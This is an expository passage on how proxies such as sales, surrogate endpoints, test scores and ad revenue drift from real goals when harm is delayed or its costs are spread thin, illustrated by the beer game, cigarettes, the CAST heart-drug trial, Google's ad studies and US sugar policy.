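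If Ainslie is right, an addict cannot tell at the moment of choice that reward has diverged from welfare, and only a comparison across time will show it. On this view, someone who steadily preferred a ruinous drug for life would count as having an unusual goal, though many people would still call that an addiction. Ainslie accepts that only an eventual loss of evolutionary fitness would distinguish the two.

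### How people handle delay

Sterman tested how people cope with delay in the beer game, a role-playing exercise from MIT. Each team has four players, who run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week they fill the orders they receive and order more beer, which takes several weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1. Every player puts a dollar into a pot, and the team with the lowest total cost wins it. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from week 5 until the end, but only the retailer sees this, and players may not talk to each other.

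Sterman analysed the 11 games, out of 48, in which players had kept accurate records. The 44 players included MIT students and business executives. Their teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used only the information the players had, although Sterman tuned the rule by simulating the game, an advantage the players lacked. Customer demand rose by four cases, but factory orders rose from four to an average peak of 32. Players ran out of beer, ordered heavily, and then received far more than they could sell.

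A short formula accounted for most of the players' decisions:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order)

α is the share of a shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and β is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. The best value of β is 1. The players averaged 0.34, and only five of the 44 exceeded two-thirds. One factory manager ignored the beer on order completely and tried to make up about two-thirds of the shortfall every week. Nothing arrived for three weeks, so this player ordered much the same beer three times over, reached 50 cases a week, and ended up with 69 in stock. Another factory manager faced an even bigger surge, counted the beer on order in full, and damped the swings.

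Afterwards, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a wave that climbed to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. They blamed customers for swings that the players themselves had caused, and many thought better demand forecasts would solve the problem. They had noticed the harm and wanted to correct it, but their solution would not have addressed the cause.

The ban on conferring makes the game harder than some real supply chains. But players also produced large cycles in an earlier experiment of Sterman's, where each one alone made the investment decisions for a simple simulated economy and had perfect information. Sterman doesn't believe real managers forget their own orders. He suggests that an industry such as commercial construction can still neglect the projects under way, because no firm knows how much its rivals are building.

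Delay can also make a bad proxy look good. In *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman describe fieldwork at a manufacturing company whose managers had production targets. Pressing workers to cut back on maintenance raised output immediately, but the breakdowns came later. The managers concluded that pressure worked and that their workers were lazy.

To isolate the effect of delay, the three researchers simulated a manager who divides a fixed amount of time among three activities. Output is A₁^(1/2) × A₂^(1/3) × A₃^(1/6), where each A is the time spent on one activity, so the best split is a half, a third and a sixth. The simulated manager learned in one of four ways. The simplest was to repeat whatever had worked well before, and the most sophisticated was a statistical regression that started with the right formula and only had to estimate the exponents.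 Without delays, the four methods reached between 94% and almost 100% of the best possible output within 240 periods. The researchers then delayed the effect of the most important activity by up to 16 periods, but the manager still assumed there was no delay. At the longer delays, all four methods did worse on average than picking a split at random and never changing it, which yields about 75% of the best possible output. Often the manager settled on a poor split and stopped looking for a better one.

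*Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (2009), the published version, reports that all four methods reliably found the best split when delays were absent or short and the manager judged them correctly. According to the earlier version, delay can still cause problems when the manager estimates it correctly. A manager who rightly traces today's output to decisions made three months ago learns which change would have helped then, but may have made different decisions since.

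Experiments give some idea of how often delay misleads people, which simulated learners can't show. In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, members of the public and experienced managers ran a simulated service firm. Longer delays pushed both groups towards strategies with quick returns, which hurts performance when a slower strategy is better. The managers had more faith in the strategies they brought with them, and did worse than the public when those strategies didn't fit the task. *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* used a similar simulation but varied delay and randomness separately. Randomness hurt learning only when delays were short, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain the damage from long delays.

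### Can a known delay be priced in?

On one view, these problems come from ignorance of a delay rather than from the delay itself. A principal who knows about the delay and has a good model of the future can estimate the late harm and subtract it from today's reward. Foresters pay to plant oaks that nobody will fell for a century, and the factory manager who counted the beer on order kept the swings small.

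But a forecast of harm is itself a proxy. People can game it by choosing convenient assumptions, and their errors appear only after the same delay. Suppose the product's maker in the earlier illustration supplies a model that puts the harm at a tenth of its true level. Nothing contradicts the model for 25 years, and by then exposure has grown almost elevenfold.

Honest mistakes can also last. Rahmandad and colleagues note that estimating a delay takes a lot of data, and that economists needed decades to agree on how long capital investment takes. Once their simulated managers had settled on a poor split, they had no sign that it was wrong, because every small change seemed to make things worse, just as it would have at the best split.

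This reply is weak when the outcomes of many earlier cases are already known. Life insurers can price deaths that are decades away because they have records of millions of people who have died, and new customers mostly die of the same causes. Their model is still a proxy, but they have checked it against the outcome many times. The reply also fails when the principal can count what is on its way, as in the beer game, or when the forecaster can't influence the result and bears the consequences of mistakes. It is strongest against forecasts about something new, where no outcome is known yet, or something that changes so fast that old cases are a poor guide.

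Even an accurate forecast won't change a decision unless the decision-maker has to bear the cost. A manager who expects to leave in three years may still skip maintenance despite knowing exactly when the machines will break down without it.

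## Cases where late harm has been measured

Simulations and laboratory games can show how delay misleads people, but not how much damage it does in practice. Researchers have measured both a proxy and a later harm for cigarettes, drugs for irregular heartbeats, calculus teaching and search advertising. The harm took from a few months to several decades to appear, and delay contributed more to it in some cases than in others.

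### Cigarettes

The market rewards a tobacco company for sales. Sales are often a fair proxy for customers' welfare, because people tend to stop buying things that hurt them. But nicotine is addictive, and the diseases smoking causes appear so late that a smoker's early experience gives little warning. Tobacco companies never took on the task of keeping smokers healthy, so that goal is the public's.

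*The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* (Jha, 2020) dates the peak of American cigarette sales to 1963 and the peak of lung cancer deaths among American men to after 1990. *Recent epidemiological studies of lung cancer mortality cigarette smoking and air pollution* estimates the lag by comparing countries. Among men aged 45 to 54, lung cancer death rates in 1958–59 had a correlation of about 0.4 with national cigarette consumption 6 and 11 years earlier, and about 0.6 with consumption 16 and 21 years earlier. Even the weaker correlation may only reflect earlier smoking, because countries that smoked heavily in 1937 mostly still did in 1952. After adjustment for 1937 consumption, the association with recent consumption became slightly negative at most ages. Among men aged 35 to 44, however, recent consumption predicted death rates nearly as well as earlier consumption did.

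Average consumption in these countries doubled between 1937 and 1957, so with a 20-year lag between smoking and death, deaths in the late 1950s reflected only about half the smoking at that time.

An Australian analysis, *Can public health policies on alcohol and tobacco reduce a cancer epidemic?*, found that national tobacco consumption best matched deaths from all cancers 20 years later for men and 22 years later for women. The same method gave lags of 20 and 19 years for alcohol, so such a match is evidence about timing but can't by itself identify the cause. The lag for a population can also differ from the lag for a person, so *Latency period of lung cancer in relation to tobacco smoking in Korea* (Bui, Kang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the two separately. It defines the individual lag as the average time from starting to smoke to diagnosis.

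In 1950 the British epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a comparison of lung cancer patients with other hospital patients. Only two of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, against 27 of the 649 men without it. The study took only about two years because enough people who had smoked for decades had already fallen ill. Sick people might misremember their habits, however, so in 1951 Doll and Hill asked British doctors how much they smoked and then recorded who died. By 1954 they had found that lung cancer deaths rose with the amount smoked.

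Cigarettes sold well but badly harmed smokers' health. Jha attributes about 41 million deaths in the United States, Britain and Canada between 1960 and 2020 to smoking. In the United States and Canada, there was roughly one death for every million cigarettes. People who start early in adult life and never quit lose about ten years of life on average. Jha says researchers have reliably established the full size of this risk only since about 2012, presumably because people who had smoked all their adult lives first had to grow old. Smokers who quit before 40 avoid nearly all the added risk of death.

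Smoking began a steady decline around the time of two official reports, from Britain's Royal College of Physicians in 1962 and the US Surgeon General in 1964. The tobacco companies had seen the evidence much earlier. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research for the company and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. Eleven months later, the leading American companies told newspaper readers across the country that there was no proof of such a link. An internal 1969 memo from the manufacturer Brown & Williamson contains the phrase "Doubt is our product." In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had deceived the public about the dangers for decades. They may have known more than these documents show, because much of the industry's research, as Jha notes, remains closed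 to outsiders.

Latency explains how cigarettes could spread for decades before anyone had good evidence against them. It doesn't explain why American sales kept rising for 13 years after Doll and Hill's first paper, or why British and Canadian sales peaked only around 1975 to 1980. It also can't explain why sales peaked later in Britain than in America, because lung cancer takes no longer to develop in Britain.

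The companies' campaign accounts for some of that extra time, but how much is hard to say. Addicted smokers also keep buying a product they know to be dangerous, and women took up smoking later than men. The delay between smoking and its harm made the campaign easier, too. Jha calls this delay a major source of confusion about cause, even among some experts. Cigarettes kill slowly in every country, so no comparison can show how much sooner sales would have fallen without the delay.

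### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra, early heartbeats. By the 1980s, doctors knew that patients with these beats had almost four times the risk of dying from heart complications. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients with severe rhythm problems, and Fleming and DeMets report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them. Fewer extra beats served as a proxy for survival, but nobody had yet tested whether the drugs saved lives.

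In medicine, such a proxy is called a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measurement or physical sign that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. Trials use surrogates because they respond sooner or more often than the outcome, which allows shorter and smaller trials.

NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) recalls that many doctors thought it would be unethical to give some patients a placebo, because the drugs so obviously worked. Sceptics still secured a trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). The investigators first gave patients a drug to see whether it suppressed their extra beats. It did in 75% of them, and only these patients were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. CAST therefore tested the drugs in people whose extra beats, the proxy, they had already reduced.

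After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. This difference amounts to about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The *Preliminary report* (1989) estimates the risk of death on the drugs at 2.5 times that on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped giving both drugs, and later results showed a higher risk of death with moricizine as well.

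Applying the same rate to all 200,000 people who took the drugs each year would be a mistake, since many of them may have had different conditions. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that doctors have made a related mistake by extending CAST's warning to patients with other kinds of heart disease, for whom there was little relevant data.

The harm in CAST appeared within months, although the trial is sometimes treated as a case of late harm. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that flecainide was approved in 1985, and that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked it to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease. CAST began enrolling patients in June 1987 and stopped using flecainide and a second drug in April 1989, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.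 A trial begun in 1985 could probably have shown the same harm by 1987.

Individual doctors had little chance of noticing the extra deaths. At the death rates in CAST, a doctor with 20 such patients would expect between one and two deaths in ten months on the drugs, and between zero and one without them. Heart attack survivors sometimes die suddenly anyway, so only a comparison group could reveal the difference.

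Even with a comparison group, investigators didn't always recognize harm. In an earlier trial of a related drug, lorcainide, 9 of 48 patients on the drug died within six weeks, against 1 of 47 on placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* calculates that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in a hundred. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was effective against irregular heartbeats and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

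Commercial interests may have contributed too. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the philosopher Bennett Holman's view that industry funding caused massive bias in this episode. If he is right, the drugs have more in common with tobacco than the usual account suggests, although the deaths still appeared quickly once researchers looked for them in a large trial.

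### When a surrogate can be trusted

In the year of CAST's first results, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out what a surrogate must do to replace the true outcome. If a treatment has no effect on the surrogate, it must have no effect on the outcome, and if it does change the surrogate, it must change the outcome too. Let λ be the death rate at time t, S the history of the surrogate up to then, and x the treatment. Prentice's two working criteria are

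λ(t; S, x) = λ(t; S)

λ(t; S) ≠ λ(t)

The lower line requires the surrogate to predict death. The upper line is much stricter. Among patients with the same surrogate history, the treatment must make no further difference to the death rate, so the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on survival.

Suppose 8% of patients with extra heartbeats die in a year, against 2% of those without. If a drug reduces the share of patients with extra beats from 80% to 20%, the overall death rate should fall from 6.8% to 3.2%. But this assumes that the 8% and 2% rates also apply to patients on the drug. If the drug is toxic and adds five percentage points to both rates, the overall death rate rises to 8.2%, even though the drug suppresses the beats just as well.

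Extra beats met the easier criterion because they did predict death. They failed the demanding one because patients on the drugs died more often even though they had fewer extra beats. Fleming and DeMets list several ways this can happen. The surrogate may be a by-product of the disease that plays no part in causing death, or the treatment may affect only one of several routes to death. They think the most important possibility is that the treatment does harm through some mechanism unrelated to the disease. They say they can only speculate about which of these explains a particular failure.

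Under Prentice's definition, a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Smoking habits may be a good surrogate for lung cancer in a trial comparing two anti-smoking lessons, but they would be useless for testing a pill meant to prevent cancer in people who keep smoking. Prentice also considers using deaths in a trial's first two years as a surrogate for all later deaths. This works only if death rates after two years don't depend on the treatment. A short trial of any new product relies on the same assumption, which would have been badly wrong for cigarettes.

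Blood pressure has worked well as a surrogate for stroke. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, analysed 18 trials covering all the main classes of blood pressure drug. They estimated that a new drug must lower systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) by at least 7.1 mmHg more than a placebo before one can confidently predict fewer strokes. The variety matters because drugs that work in different ways are unlikely to share a hidden side effect.

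This success does not carry over to every outcome. Lassere and colleagues could find no reduction in blood pressure large enough to predict fewer deaths from all causes in a new trial. Lower pressure does seem to save lives on average, even though the result of a single new trial is hard to predict. *Update of the clinical guideline for hypertension diagnosis and treatment in Iran* cites an analysis of 123 studies in which each 10 mmHg reduction cut deaths from all causes by 9–13%.

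Surrogates remain common. The FDA based 45% of its new drug approvals from 2010 to 2012 on them, according to its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*. It can also approve a drug for a serious disease on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, while companies collect further data. Such follow-up can catch a harmful drug. Fleming and DeMets describe flosequinan, a heart failure drug that the FDA approved on condition that a trial measure its effect on deaths. The trial found 43% more deaths on the drug, and the manufacturer withdrew it. But *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* counts about 194 uses of surrogates to approve cancer drugs since 1992 and finds that the agency rarely demands strict confirmation afterwards. In about a third of those uses, the surrogate was new to that type of cancer, and its link with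 survival was often weak or missing.

### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

Holmström and Milgrom's worry about paying teachers by test scores is hard to check, because good students may choose good teachers. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its compulsory courses. Everyone taking introductory calculus followed the same syllabus and sat the same exams. Each professor marked one question for all students, so an easy marker couldn't raise the grades of one class alone. Students then had to take further courses in mathematics, science and engineering, however badly they had done in the first.

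The proxies were students' scores in the calculus course and their ratings of the professor. Carrell and West compared both with the same students' results in courses taken months or years later, which they used to measure lasting learning.

A professor one standard deviation above average raised students' scores in the current calculus course by about 0.05 standard deviations. Professors differed by about the same amount in their effect on later courses, but Carrell and West found that those who ranked higher on one effect tended to rank lower on the other, with a correlation of −0.68. Student ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with current results and −0.31 with later ones. The professor who ranked last for later learning ranked sixth in student ratings and seventh for current scores. Students of professors with more than three years' experience scored lower in the current course but higher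 in later ones.

Carrell and West conclude that professors who excel at raising current scores harm their students' later performance, but the evidence for harm is weaker than it appears from the rankings. Their main statistical model gives a covariance of −0.0004 between professors' effects on current and later performance. This is a correlation of only about −0.15, and the confidence interval includes positive values. The rankings use estimates that the model has already adjusted, which may make the relationship look stronger than it is. In an earlier version covering all subjects, Carrell and West found that student ratings were poor predictors of later achievement, a milder result than the negative correlation for calculus. The safer conclusion is that current scores and ratings are poor guides to later learning, which is still a problem for a university that bases promotions on them.

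Random assignment shows that the professors caused these differences, but it doesn't isolate the effect of delay. Later courses differ from the calculus exam in content as well as timing. Professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have coached students on its questions while others taught the subject more broadly. If so, a different exam in the same week might have revealed the gap. Carrell and West also suggest that students who did badly in calculus may have worked harder afterwards, in which case the later scores partly reflect that extra effort.

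The study measured the gap but did not close it. It cites a proposal to write entirely new questions for each exam, which would remove the incentive to coach students on old ones. The score would then be harder to game, but it would still only measure how students perform at the time of the exam.

### Learning to ignore ads

Internet companies usually judge a change by an A/B test, in which some users see the existing version, A, and others see the new one, B. These tests often last only days. If B shows more ads, revenue may rise at once and then fall as users learn to ignore them, a response known as ad blindness. In that case, short-term revenue is a poor proxy for long-term revenue.

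Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 10% while users behave as before, but users eventually click 15% less. Suppose also that the drop in clicking approaches its limit exponentially, with a time constant of 60 days. A one-week test would show revenue up by about 8%. The gain would disappear after eight weeks, and revenue would end up 6.5% below its original level.

Running the test for longer doesn't solve the problem, as Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang found at Google (*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, 2015). Seasons and updates to other parts of the system also change how much revenue the extra ads bring in, and these changes can hide the small effect of users' learning. So the team added a stage in which both groups saw the same version, after one had seen A and the other B for about three months. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from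 what they had seen before.

That method produces no result until the three months are over. To follow the learning as it happened, the team picked a new random sample each day from users who normally saw A and showed them B for that day only. The team compared this sample with the people who had been seeing B all along. Both groups saw identical ads that day, so the difference between them measured how much the long-term group had learned so far. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, along roughly exponential curves. In some cases it rose, because people who saw good ads learned to pay more attention.

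Of the four cases, this one gives the clearest evidence about delay. The team measured the same behaviour early and late, after random assignment, so the difference can't come from switching to another test or from one group being less healthy at the start. The study relies on cookies, small files that identify a browser, and people who keep their cookies for months may be unusual. The team considered this bias and thought it unlikely, partly because ad quality predicted the changes so well.

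Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and its team reports that both users and the business benefited. These are Google's own accounts of its successes, and results may differ on other platforms. In an experiment on Facebook, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) hid 82% of the ads and found that people spent only 6% more time there. Time on a platform differs from willingness to click, so the results don't conflict, but they suggest that cutting ads won't be profitable everywhere.

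Google could not run a three-month study for every change, so its team built a model that predicts the long-term effect from immediately available measurements. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, identify the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it links to as the main influences on that effect. Because the corrected metric relies on these predictions, it is also a proxy, although the team has checked it against long-term results. The team had few such results because each took about three months to collect. The model covers changes to which ads appear and how many, but the team found the effects of changing the page's design much harder to predict.

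## Benefits for a few and costs spread over many

Google had good reason to correct its measure of ad revenue, because it stood to lose clicks itself. Often, though, the people who gain from a proxy are not the people harmed when it fails. When a few people gain a lot and many each lose a little, those who lose may do nothing even if they all know about the harm.

The economist Mancur Olson (1965) explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action*. Firms in a competitive market would all earn more if they all produced less, because the price would rise. But a firm that cuts its own output loses sales and barely moves the price, so each firm keeps producing and the price falls. Olson argued that these firms face the same problem when they want a tariff or a price support from the government. Lobbying takes money and time, and if it succeeds, every firm gets the higher price, including those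 that gave nothing. A self-interested owner therefore leaves the lobbying to others, even if everyone in the industry believes the policy would help.

Olson argues that in a large group nobody notices one missing contribution, so an owner who stops paying need not fear that others will follow. Loyalty or ideology might lead people to contribute when self-interest does not, but he doubts that they are enough. Patriotism is one of the strongest loyalties, yet no major modern state has funded itself through voluntary contributions, and so they all collect taxes.

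The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that this argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", a name that leaves out Olson's exceptions for small groups and for groups that can compel or reward their members. According to a profile of Olson on the economics website Econlib, he thought collective action could succeed, but organisers would have to give people a reason to pay. Small groups can act together more easily because they cost less to organise and each member gets a larger share of the benefit. Lecture notes from UC San Diego explain that a member who gains enough may even pay for everything while the others contribute nothing.

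### Wilson's table

Wilson's *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Stanford GSB's teaching slide *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001) gives one example of each combination.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
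| **Many pay** | Client politics (work on rivers and harbours) | Majoritarian politics (higher welfare payments) |

In client politics, a policy benefits a few people and spreads its costs over many. The few have good reason to lobby for it, and the many hardly notice the costs. In entrepreneurial politics, the costs fall on a few and the benefits are spread over many. The few have good reason to resist, so the policy usually needs someone, the entrepreneur, to take up the cause of the many.

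Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, points out that Wilson was classifying changes in policy, so the same programme can fall into two categories. Creating a subsidy for a small industry is client politics, but abolishing it is entrepreneurial politics because it takes a lot from a few people and gives a little to many. Abolishing the subsidy therefore needs an entrepreneur, even if creating it didn't.

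Wilson's book contains studies of nine regulatory programmes. He wanted to test theories he thought were misguided, such as capture, the idea that industries come to control the agencies that regulate them. But he followed no particular scheme in choosing the agencies, as DeLong observes in *Models of Regulation*, so the studies can't show how common each kind of politics is.

A diffuse cost, which is spread over many people, differs from an externality, which is a cost to someone outside the transaction. If a factory's waste kills the fish at the only fish farm downstream, the cost is external but not diffuse, and the fish farmer has a strong reason to sue. If a cartel of bakeries adds a cent to the price of bread, the cost is diffuse but not external, because it falls on the bakeries' own customers. Car exhaust is both external and diffuse. A diffuse cost can also be immediate, since customers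 pay the extra cent when they buy the bread.

### What American sugar support costs

The United States supports its sugar growers mainly by keeping the price high. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) lends money to sugar processors and takes sugar as security. If the price falls too low, processors can hand over the sugar and keep the money, so the loan rate acts as a minimum price. To avoid having to take the sugar, the government limits how much foreign sugar can enter at a low tariff and how much domestic processors can sell. In 2022, refined beet sugar cost 52.3 cents a pound wholesale in America, against 24.2 cents on the world market. The programme doesn't account for all of that gap, partly because shipping adds to the price of imported sugar and the world price would probably rise if Americans bought more of it.

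The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published the latest official estimates of the programme's effects in *Sugar Program* (2023). It found that sugar users, including refiners, food manufacturers and shoppers, lose $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year, while producers gain $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion. The country as a whole loses about $1 billion.

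Shoppers bear $1.0 billion to $3.4 billion of the cost, depending on how much of it manufacturers pass on. GAO puts this at $3 to $10 a person. That is $8 to $26 for each of the 131.2 million households listed for 2022 in FRED's *Total Households (TTLHH)* (2025), a Federal Reserve data page. About 14,000 sugar farms gain an average of $100,000 to $190,000 each. The largest 1% of farms planted 25% of the acreage. If the gains are proportional to acreage, those 140 farms receive $2.5 million to $4.8 million each. In GAO's source, each rental arrangement counts as a separate farm, so the gain per farmer may be larger.

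These figures are rough because they rest on studies from 2000, 2002 and 2020. Adjusted for inflation, the gap between American and world refined sugar prices was 18 to 25 cents a pound in 2000 and 28 to 36 cents in 2022.

Suppose that $1,000 of campaigning changes the programme's chance of surviving another year by one in a thousand (an invented figure). Shoppers together have up to $3.4 billion at stake, so spending $1,000 to oppose the programme is worth up to $3.4 million to them. But a single household with $26 at stake would gain less than three cents from spending that $1,000. The average farm, with $190,000 at stake, would gain only $190 from spending it to defend the programme, so it would lose money too. Only farms that gain more than $1 million a year from the programme would get their money back.

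So Olson's problem affects growers as well as shoppers, but the largest farms allow growers to overcome it. Growers also have existing organisations they can use. USDA gave sales allocations to 13 processors in 2022, and at least 11 of them were cooperatives or belonged to families or companies that also own sugar farms.

John and colleagues list votes as a proxy for good government, though they know of no earlier work that explicitly treats elections this way. *Agency Clientele Relationships* describes the economist Sam Peltzman's model, in which a politician seeks only votes. Producers have more at stake than consumers and can organise more easily, so they offer more political support, and policy favours them. The politician's support then reflects both how well people are organised and how well they are governed.

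Ignorance can't explain why the sugar programme lasts, because estimates of its cost have been published. *Sugar Price Controls Sharply Criticized* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) reported a GAO estimate that the programme added at least $1.4 billion a year to the cost of food. A later GAO report, *Sugar Program*, put the cost to users at $1.9 billion for 1998. The federal budget shows less of this cost. The law requires USDA to run the programme at no cost to the government as far as it can, and people pay through shop prices rather than taxes, so a programme that costs them billions can look free.

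In 2025 Congress raised the minimum for raw cane sugar from 19.75 to 24.00 cents a pound, and for refined beet sugar from about 25.4 to 32.77 cents (USDA, 2025). It also extended the programme through 2031 (Oklahoma Farm Report). A higher minimum protects growers when prices fall, but it doesn't always raise the market price, which in 2022 was already well above the new minimum. In February 2026 USDA announced additional one-time payments to growers (Capital Press, *USDA announces new aid to sugar farmers*, 2026).

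### When each effect is too small to detect

Anyone can compare two sugar prices, but other diffuse costs are hard to detect because the effect in each observation is small compared with ordinary variation. This statistical problem can arise even when the victims have a great deal at stake.

Suppose investigators want to know whether a product makes an illness more common, so they compare a group of users with an equal group of non-users. The number of people they need in each group is about

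16p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the base rate of the illness (strictly, the average of the two groups' rates) and d is the difference between those two rates. The term p(1 − p) measures how much a yes-or-no outcome varies from person to person. The 16 comes from the usual standards of a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

If the product raises the yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000, p is 0.00105 and d is 0.0001, so each group needs about 1.7 million people. In groups that large, investigators would expect about 1,700 cases among non-users and 1,870 among users. Chance typically shifts the difference by about 60 cases, so a gap of 170 is unlikely to be due to chance. In groups of 10,000, they would expect 10 cases and 11, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Yet if 100 million people use the product, it causes 10,000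 extra cases a year.

Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. In the heart-drug trial CAST, about 7.7% of patients died on the drugs and 3.0% on placebo. Under the rule, detecting a difference that large takes only about 380 patients per group, and CAST had nearly twice that many. The same arithmetic applies to an AI model that harms a small share of its users.

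The rule assumes that the illness has other causes too. If a product caused a disease that almost nobody else gets, a handful of cases might be enough to reveal the link. A large sample reduces only the effect of chance, not the effect of other differences between the groups. If users are slightly older than non-users, comparing 1.7 million of each may precisely measure the effect of age instead of the effect of the product.

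The sugar programme's cost is politically diffuse, since each household loses too little to bother with. A rare fatal side effect is diffuse in a statistical sense, because the victim's family has lost far more than $26 and might sue, but can't tell whether the product was responsible. Pooling medical records would help that family, but it would do little for sugar buyers, who need someone to represent them as a group.

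### Does a diffuse cost make a proxy drift?

The argument that diffuse costs lead a proxy to drift has three premises: people who each lose a little don't organise, correction is weak if they don't organise, and the proxy moves further from the goal if correction is weak.

The US sugar programme mostly supports the claim that people who each bear a small share of a cost don't organise, but some groups do speak for them. In *The Tariff-ying Truth About the No-Cost Sugar Program*, the National Taxpayers Union calls on Congress to reform the programme for the sake of consumers. The losers also include companies with a lot at stake. Sugar makes up as much as 9 to 10% of the cost of materials for makers of sweets and chocolate, and food companies have their own lobby, the Sweetener Users Association.

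That lobby has usually opposed higher support prices. In 2025, however, it backed the increase and helped persuade Congress, according to The Fence Post's *Sugar industry wins higher support prices, but faces other problems*. Companies that can pass on the cost have less reason to fight an increase, and GAO's estimates of the manufacturers' share of the cost range from nothing to 55%. Manufacturers' interests only partly overlap with those of shoppers.

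Of those who lose from the programme, workers may be the least likely to complain. One of the studies GAO reviewed estimates that the programme reduces employment in food manufacturing by about 18,500 workers. A missed job is a large loss, but someone whom a sweet factory never hired has no way of knowing that sugar policy was the reason.

Correction might still be strong if political outcomes depend on the size of losses as well as on organisation. In *A Theory of Competition among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, Gary Becker (1983) modelled a contest between a group that receives a subsidy and a group that pays for it. Every group suffers from free riding, so a group's influence depends on how well it controls free riding compared with its opponents. It also depends on how wasteful the subsidy is. If a subsidy costs the losers $3 for every dollar the winners receive, the losers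 have more reason to resist than if it costs them $1.10, while the winners have no more reason to defend it. Becker therefore expected competition to limit wasteful policies and to favour cheaper ways of making the same transfer.

At the midpoints of GAO's ranges, sugar users lose about $1.50 for every dollar that producers gain. Becker's model allows such a programme to survive. It predicts that successful groups will tend to be small compared with the groups that pay for them, because the burden on each payer is then light. Becker agrees with Olson on this. His model gives a reason to expect the damage to be limited, but the limit may still be billions of dollars a year.

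The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull (2012), in *Strength in Numbers*, disagrees with Olson more directly. He argues that diffuse groups can organise well enough, and that their main difficulty is convincing legislators that their aims are more legitimate than industry's. They do this through what he calls legitimacy coalitions, in which activists, regulators and some companies unite around a story about the public interest, such as protecting people from harm. Trumbull argues that this is why industry has had less power than people think over farm policy in Europe and drug policy in the United States.

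Such cases show that diffuse interests don't always lose, but not how often they win. Concentrated groups can also appeal to the public interest. American growers say they could compete in a free market but not against subsidised foreign sugar. GAO's figures give this some support, since American production costs are slightly below the world average. But American sugar farms got 42% of their revenue from government support in 2021, compared with 17% in India and none in Brazil, the world's largest exporter.

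A harm can also be corrected without the losers organising if someone else has a reason to act for them. Suppose a bank overcharges ten million customers by $10 each. No customer would go to court for $10, but a lawyer who can sue on behalf of all of them and keep a quarter of the $100 million stands to make $25 million. Journalists can build careers on exposing harms that barely affect each reader. A campaign group needs only a few generous donors. GAO is funded by taxes, the same compulsion that Olson thought large groups need, and members of Congress requested its sugar reports in 1993 and 2023.

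Volkswagen's exhaust fits this pattern because it harmed many people slightly and outside researchers exposed it. The pollution limits that the company evaded cost a few carmakers a lot and benefit nearly everyone. The international agreement to protect the ozone layer also has widely spread benefits.

These substitutes work best when the harm breaks a law. A court can order a bank to repay customers it overcharged, but Congress authorised the sugar programme, so there is nobody to sue. Publicity hasn't been enough either, despite more than thirty years of critical reports. Congress also renews sugar support inside much larger bills, which probably makes it harder to end, because a legislator can't vote against it without voting against everything else in the bill.

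The last premise, that weak correction lets the proxy drift, holds only if something pushes the proxy away from the goal. Sugar policy doesn't show steady drift. USDA calls the 2025 increase in loan rates, which set the minimum price, the first meaningful one in 40 years. Consumer prices roughly tripled over that time, so the minimum price had lost more than half of its real value. If growers could get whatever they asked for, they would presumably not have waited so long for an increase.

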